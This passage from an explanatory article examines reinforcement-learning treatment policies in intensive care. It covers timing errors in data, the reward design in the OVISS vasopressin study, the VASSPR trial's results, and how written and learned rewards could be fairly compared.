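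Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 55 mm Hg at 8:15 and the clinician starts norepinephrine. The pressure recovers, and the average from 8:00 to noon is 70. The processed data show a patient with a pressure of 70 who received norepinephrine. The low pressure that prompted the treatment is lost, and the state that is supposed to precede the drug includes part of the drug's effect.

Emory reports that policies trained this way would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, they did not change mortality, whereas policies trained on correctly aligned data reduced it by 8–10%. These deaths are simulated, so the percentages depend on the simulator. Shifting the treatments by one step corrects the error, so that the summary from 8:00 to noon is paired with the treatment given after noon.

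Retrospective evaluation can't reveal the mistake if the test data contain it too. Tang says the resulting scores are inflated and "look great on paper but will fail in practice." *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found a related problem in a simulated trial. Clinicians make decisions at irregular intervals, and converting these to a regular schedule can produce a policy that performs badly with any other timing. Standard evaluation on data with the same regular schedule doesn't reveal the weakness.

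Emory's account concerns the policies, but we can infer how the mistake would affect a learned reward. Suppose 100 windows begin with low blood pressure and 100 with normal pressure. Clinicians give a vasopressor in 80 of the low-pressure windows and 10 of the normal-pressure ones. In 60 of the 80 treated low-pressure windows, the pressure recovers soon enough for the window's average to be normal. The other windows keep their original label.

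| Blood pressure | Treated, correct timing | Inferred value of treating | Treated, misaligned | Inferred value of treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 of 100 | +1.39 | 20 of 40 | 0 |
| Normal | 10 of 100 | −2.20 | 70 of 160 | −0.25 |

The inferred values compare treating with not treating, under the Boltzmann-rational model with α = 1. With the correct timing, clinicians clearly want to treat low pressure and leave normal pressure alone. With the misaligned data, they appear indifferent about whether to treat low pressure and only slightly opposed to treating normal pressure. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would try to infer a reward that explains this apparent indifference.

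Misaligned data affects a written reward less than a learned one. A policy trained on the data would misestimate the drugs' effects, but the written reward would still penalize low blood pressure, so researchers could correct the timing and retrain the policy with the same reward. They would have to infer a learned reward again. Shorter windows should reduce the distortion, because less can change between the decision and the end of the window.

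### Early vasopressin, on paper and in a trial

A retrospective estimate is easier to judge when a trial has addressed a similar question. Vasopressin is a second vasopressor that clinicians may add when norepinephrine isn't enough, and they disagree about when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals to train a rule for deciding each hour whether to start the drug. The study, known as OVISS, is among the more careful in the field and tested the rule on patients from 227 other hospitals.

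The reward in *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) is hand-written. It combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. Its values include −20 for death and +1 for a decrease in norepinephrine. The discount factor is 0.99.

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, compared with 31% under their clinicians. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. By weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when the clinician's decision matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

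Preventing deaths can't account for most of the 31 points if death subtracts 20 points once and survival adds none. At most 43% of patients died in any of the external datasets, so preventing every death would add less than 9 points per patient. The rest would have to come from the smaller rewards. Murray and colleagues note more generally that small rewards repeated over many hours can outweigh the penalty for death. They add that OVISS tested equal weights for all parts of the reward, which made death count for even less, and that a test in which death dominated would have been more useful.

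The reward also favours vasopressin for reasons largely unrelated to recovery. Adding vasopressin tends to reduce how much norepinephrine a patient needs, which earns a reward directly and can also improve the SOFA score. A policy that only replaced norepinephrine with vasopressin could therefore look beneficial.

The odds ratio for death avoids this problem but is still subject to confounding. Unrecorded severity would probably make early vasopressin look worse than it is, since sicker patients are more likely to get it. Other unrecorded differences could make it look better. A team that adds vasopressin promptly may also be quick to give the right antibiotic and drain an abscess, and the data did not include the source of infection or when staff controlled it.

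To address this, Kalimouttou and colleagues added features of each hospital and intensive-care unit to the analysis, repeated it in restricted groups, and tested an outcome that vasopressin shouldn't affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. It was 1.46, according to Murray and colleagues. That is low for a condition as varied as septic shock. A factor that raised both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome by 46% could account for the whole association.

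In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS shows that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. A randomised trial has since tested the claim about earlier vasopressin.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial at thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated between two strategies in a randomised order. One recommended starting a fixed dose of vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended waiting until 0.4. Clinicians knew which strategy was in force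 and could depart from it.

Ithan Peltan and colleagues published the results in October 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, not a significant reduction. The strategies did change treatment. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one.

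The trial tested fixed thresholds, not the OVISS rule, which uses many features of each patient, so it can't show that the rule would fail. The rule may pick out the patients who benefit from early vasopressin, while under a fixed threshold many patients who don't benefit also receive it.

An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower a death rate of 33.0% to 28.5%, a fall of 4.5 percentage points, while the trial found a fall of 1.2 points. Some of this gap is expected, because the trial's two groups differed less from each other in vasopressin use than the rule differed from clinicians. Chance may also explain some of it. With two groups of about 2,000, the margin of error is roughly 3 points either way, and possibly more because whole hospitals switched together. A modest benefit remains possible, but the broad reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, now has much less support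 than it seemed to have in 2025.

### What a fair comparison would involve

OVISS compared clinicians with a policy trained on one written reward. Comparing a written reward with a learned one is harder, because the two resulting policies may differ from each other less than either differs from usual care. Zhao describes six stages of evidence for a healthcare policy, each depending on the ones before it: a clinically sound formulation, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of benefit, stress tests, a prospective study, and monitoring after deployment. Zhao finds that most published work consists of policies developed on past records, and treats such work as an early result, useful for finding promising treatments and ruling out unsupported ones.

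A comparison could begin in a simulator, where the researchers know the true goal. They would generate records from simulated clinicians who pursue that goal imperfectly. One team would infer a reward from the doses, and another would write one after talking to clinicians, without seeing the simulator's formula for the goal. Both teams would use the same records, patient features, training algorithm and limits on unusual doses. The researchers would then run each team's policy in the simulator and compare how the simulated patients fared. They should also test a policy that only imitates the simulated clinicians, because inferring a reward adds nothing if the resulting policy does no better than imitation.

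The result would depend on how the simulated clinicians make mistakes. If they are Boltzmann-rational and every reason for a dose is in the record, the task is easy for inverse reinforcement learning. A fair test would add shared false beliefs, hidden bleeding and irregular timing, and measure how much of each the learned reward can tolerate. It would also give the team writing the reward incomplete advice, as real clinicians do. The platform in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) could be a starting point. It simulates four clinical tasks with noise, missing data and variation in how patients respond to drugs. Common reinforcement learning algorithms performed inconsistently when these conditions changed, so a win in one simulation would not be enough to show which reward is better.

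The next step would be to use real records, mainly to eliminate bad policies. Zhao recommends at least two kinds of off-policy evaluation, with confidence intervals, the effective sample size, the policy's distance from clinicians' practice, and the share of decisions that the data can't reliably support. Researchers should also vary the reward's weights. If small changes to a reward lead to very different treatment, Zhao argues, the study has found a problem with the specification and hasn't shown which reward is better. Researchers could test a learned reward in the same way, for instance by inferring it again from a different sample of clinicians.

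Clinicians could then review individual cases, seeing the patient's chart up to each dosing decision and the two recommended doses and the recorded one, unlabelled and in random order. They would not know how the patient fared, which avoids the hindsight that affects discharge summaries. They may still prefer familiar doses, which would favour the policy closer to current practice. Their judgement is probably more useful for spotting dangerous recommendations than for deciding which reward is better.

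Both policies could next run silently on current patients, with their recommendations hidden from clinicians. A live system can't use a blood pressure that hasn't been measured yet, so silent running would expose the timing mistake that retrospective tests miss. It would also show whether laboratory results arrive in time and how often the two policies disagree. It can't show which policy helps patients, because nobody acts on the recommendations.

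Only a trial can show which reward is better. Hospitals could alternate between the two policies and usual care, as they alternated between thresholds in the vasopressin trial. People who designed neither reward should choose the outcomes in advance. For heparin, these could be serious bleeds, new clots and deaths, but not time in the aPTT range, because the written reward is based on it. The researchers would also need to record when clinicians override the policies' advice. Zhao points out that such a trial evaluates the combined decisions of the clinician and the system, so a policy that doctors often reject may do little good even if its doses are right.

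Such a trial might have to be very large. Researchers would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the two vasopressin thresholds, before allowing for patients being grouped by hospital. Two policies that both stay close to clinicians' doses might differ by even less. Silent running could identify the kinds of patients for whom the policies recommend clearly different doses, and enrolling only those patients could make the trial smaller.
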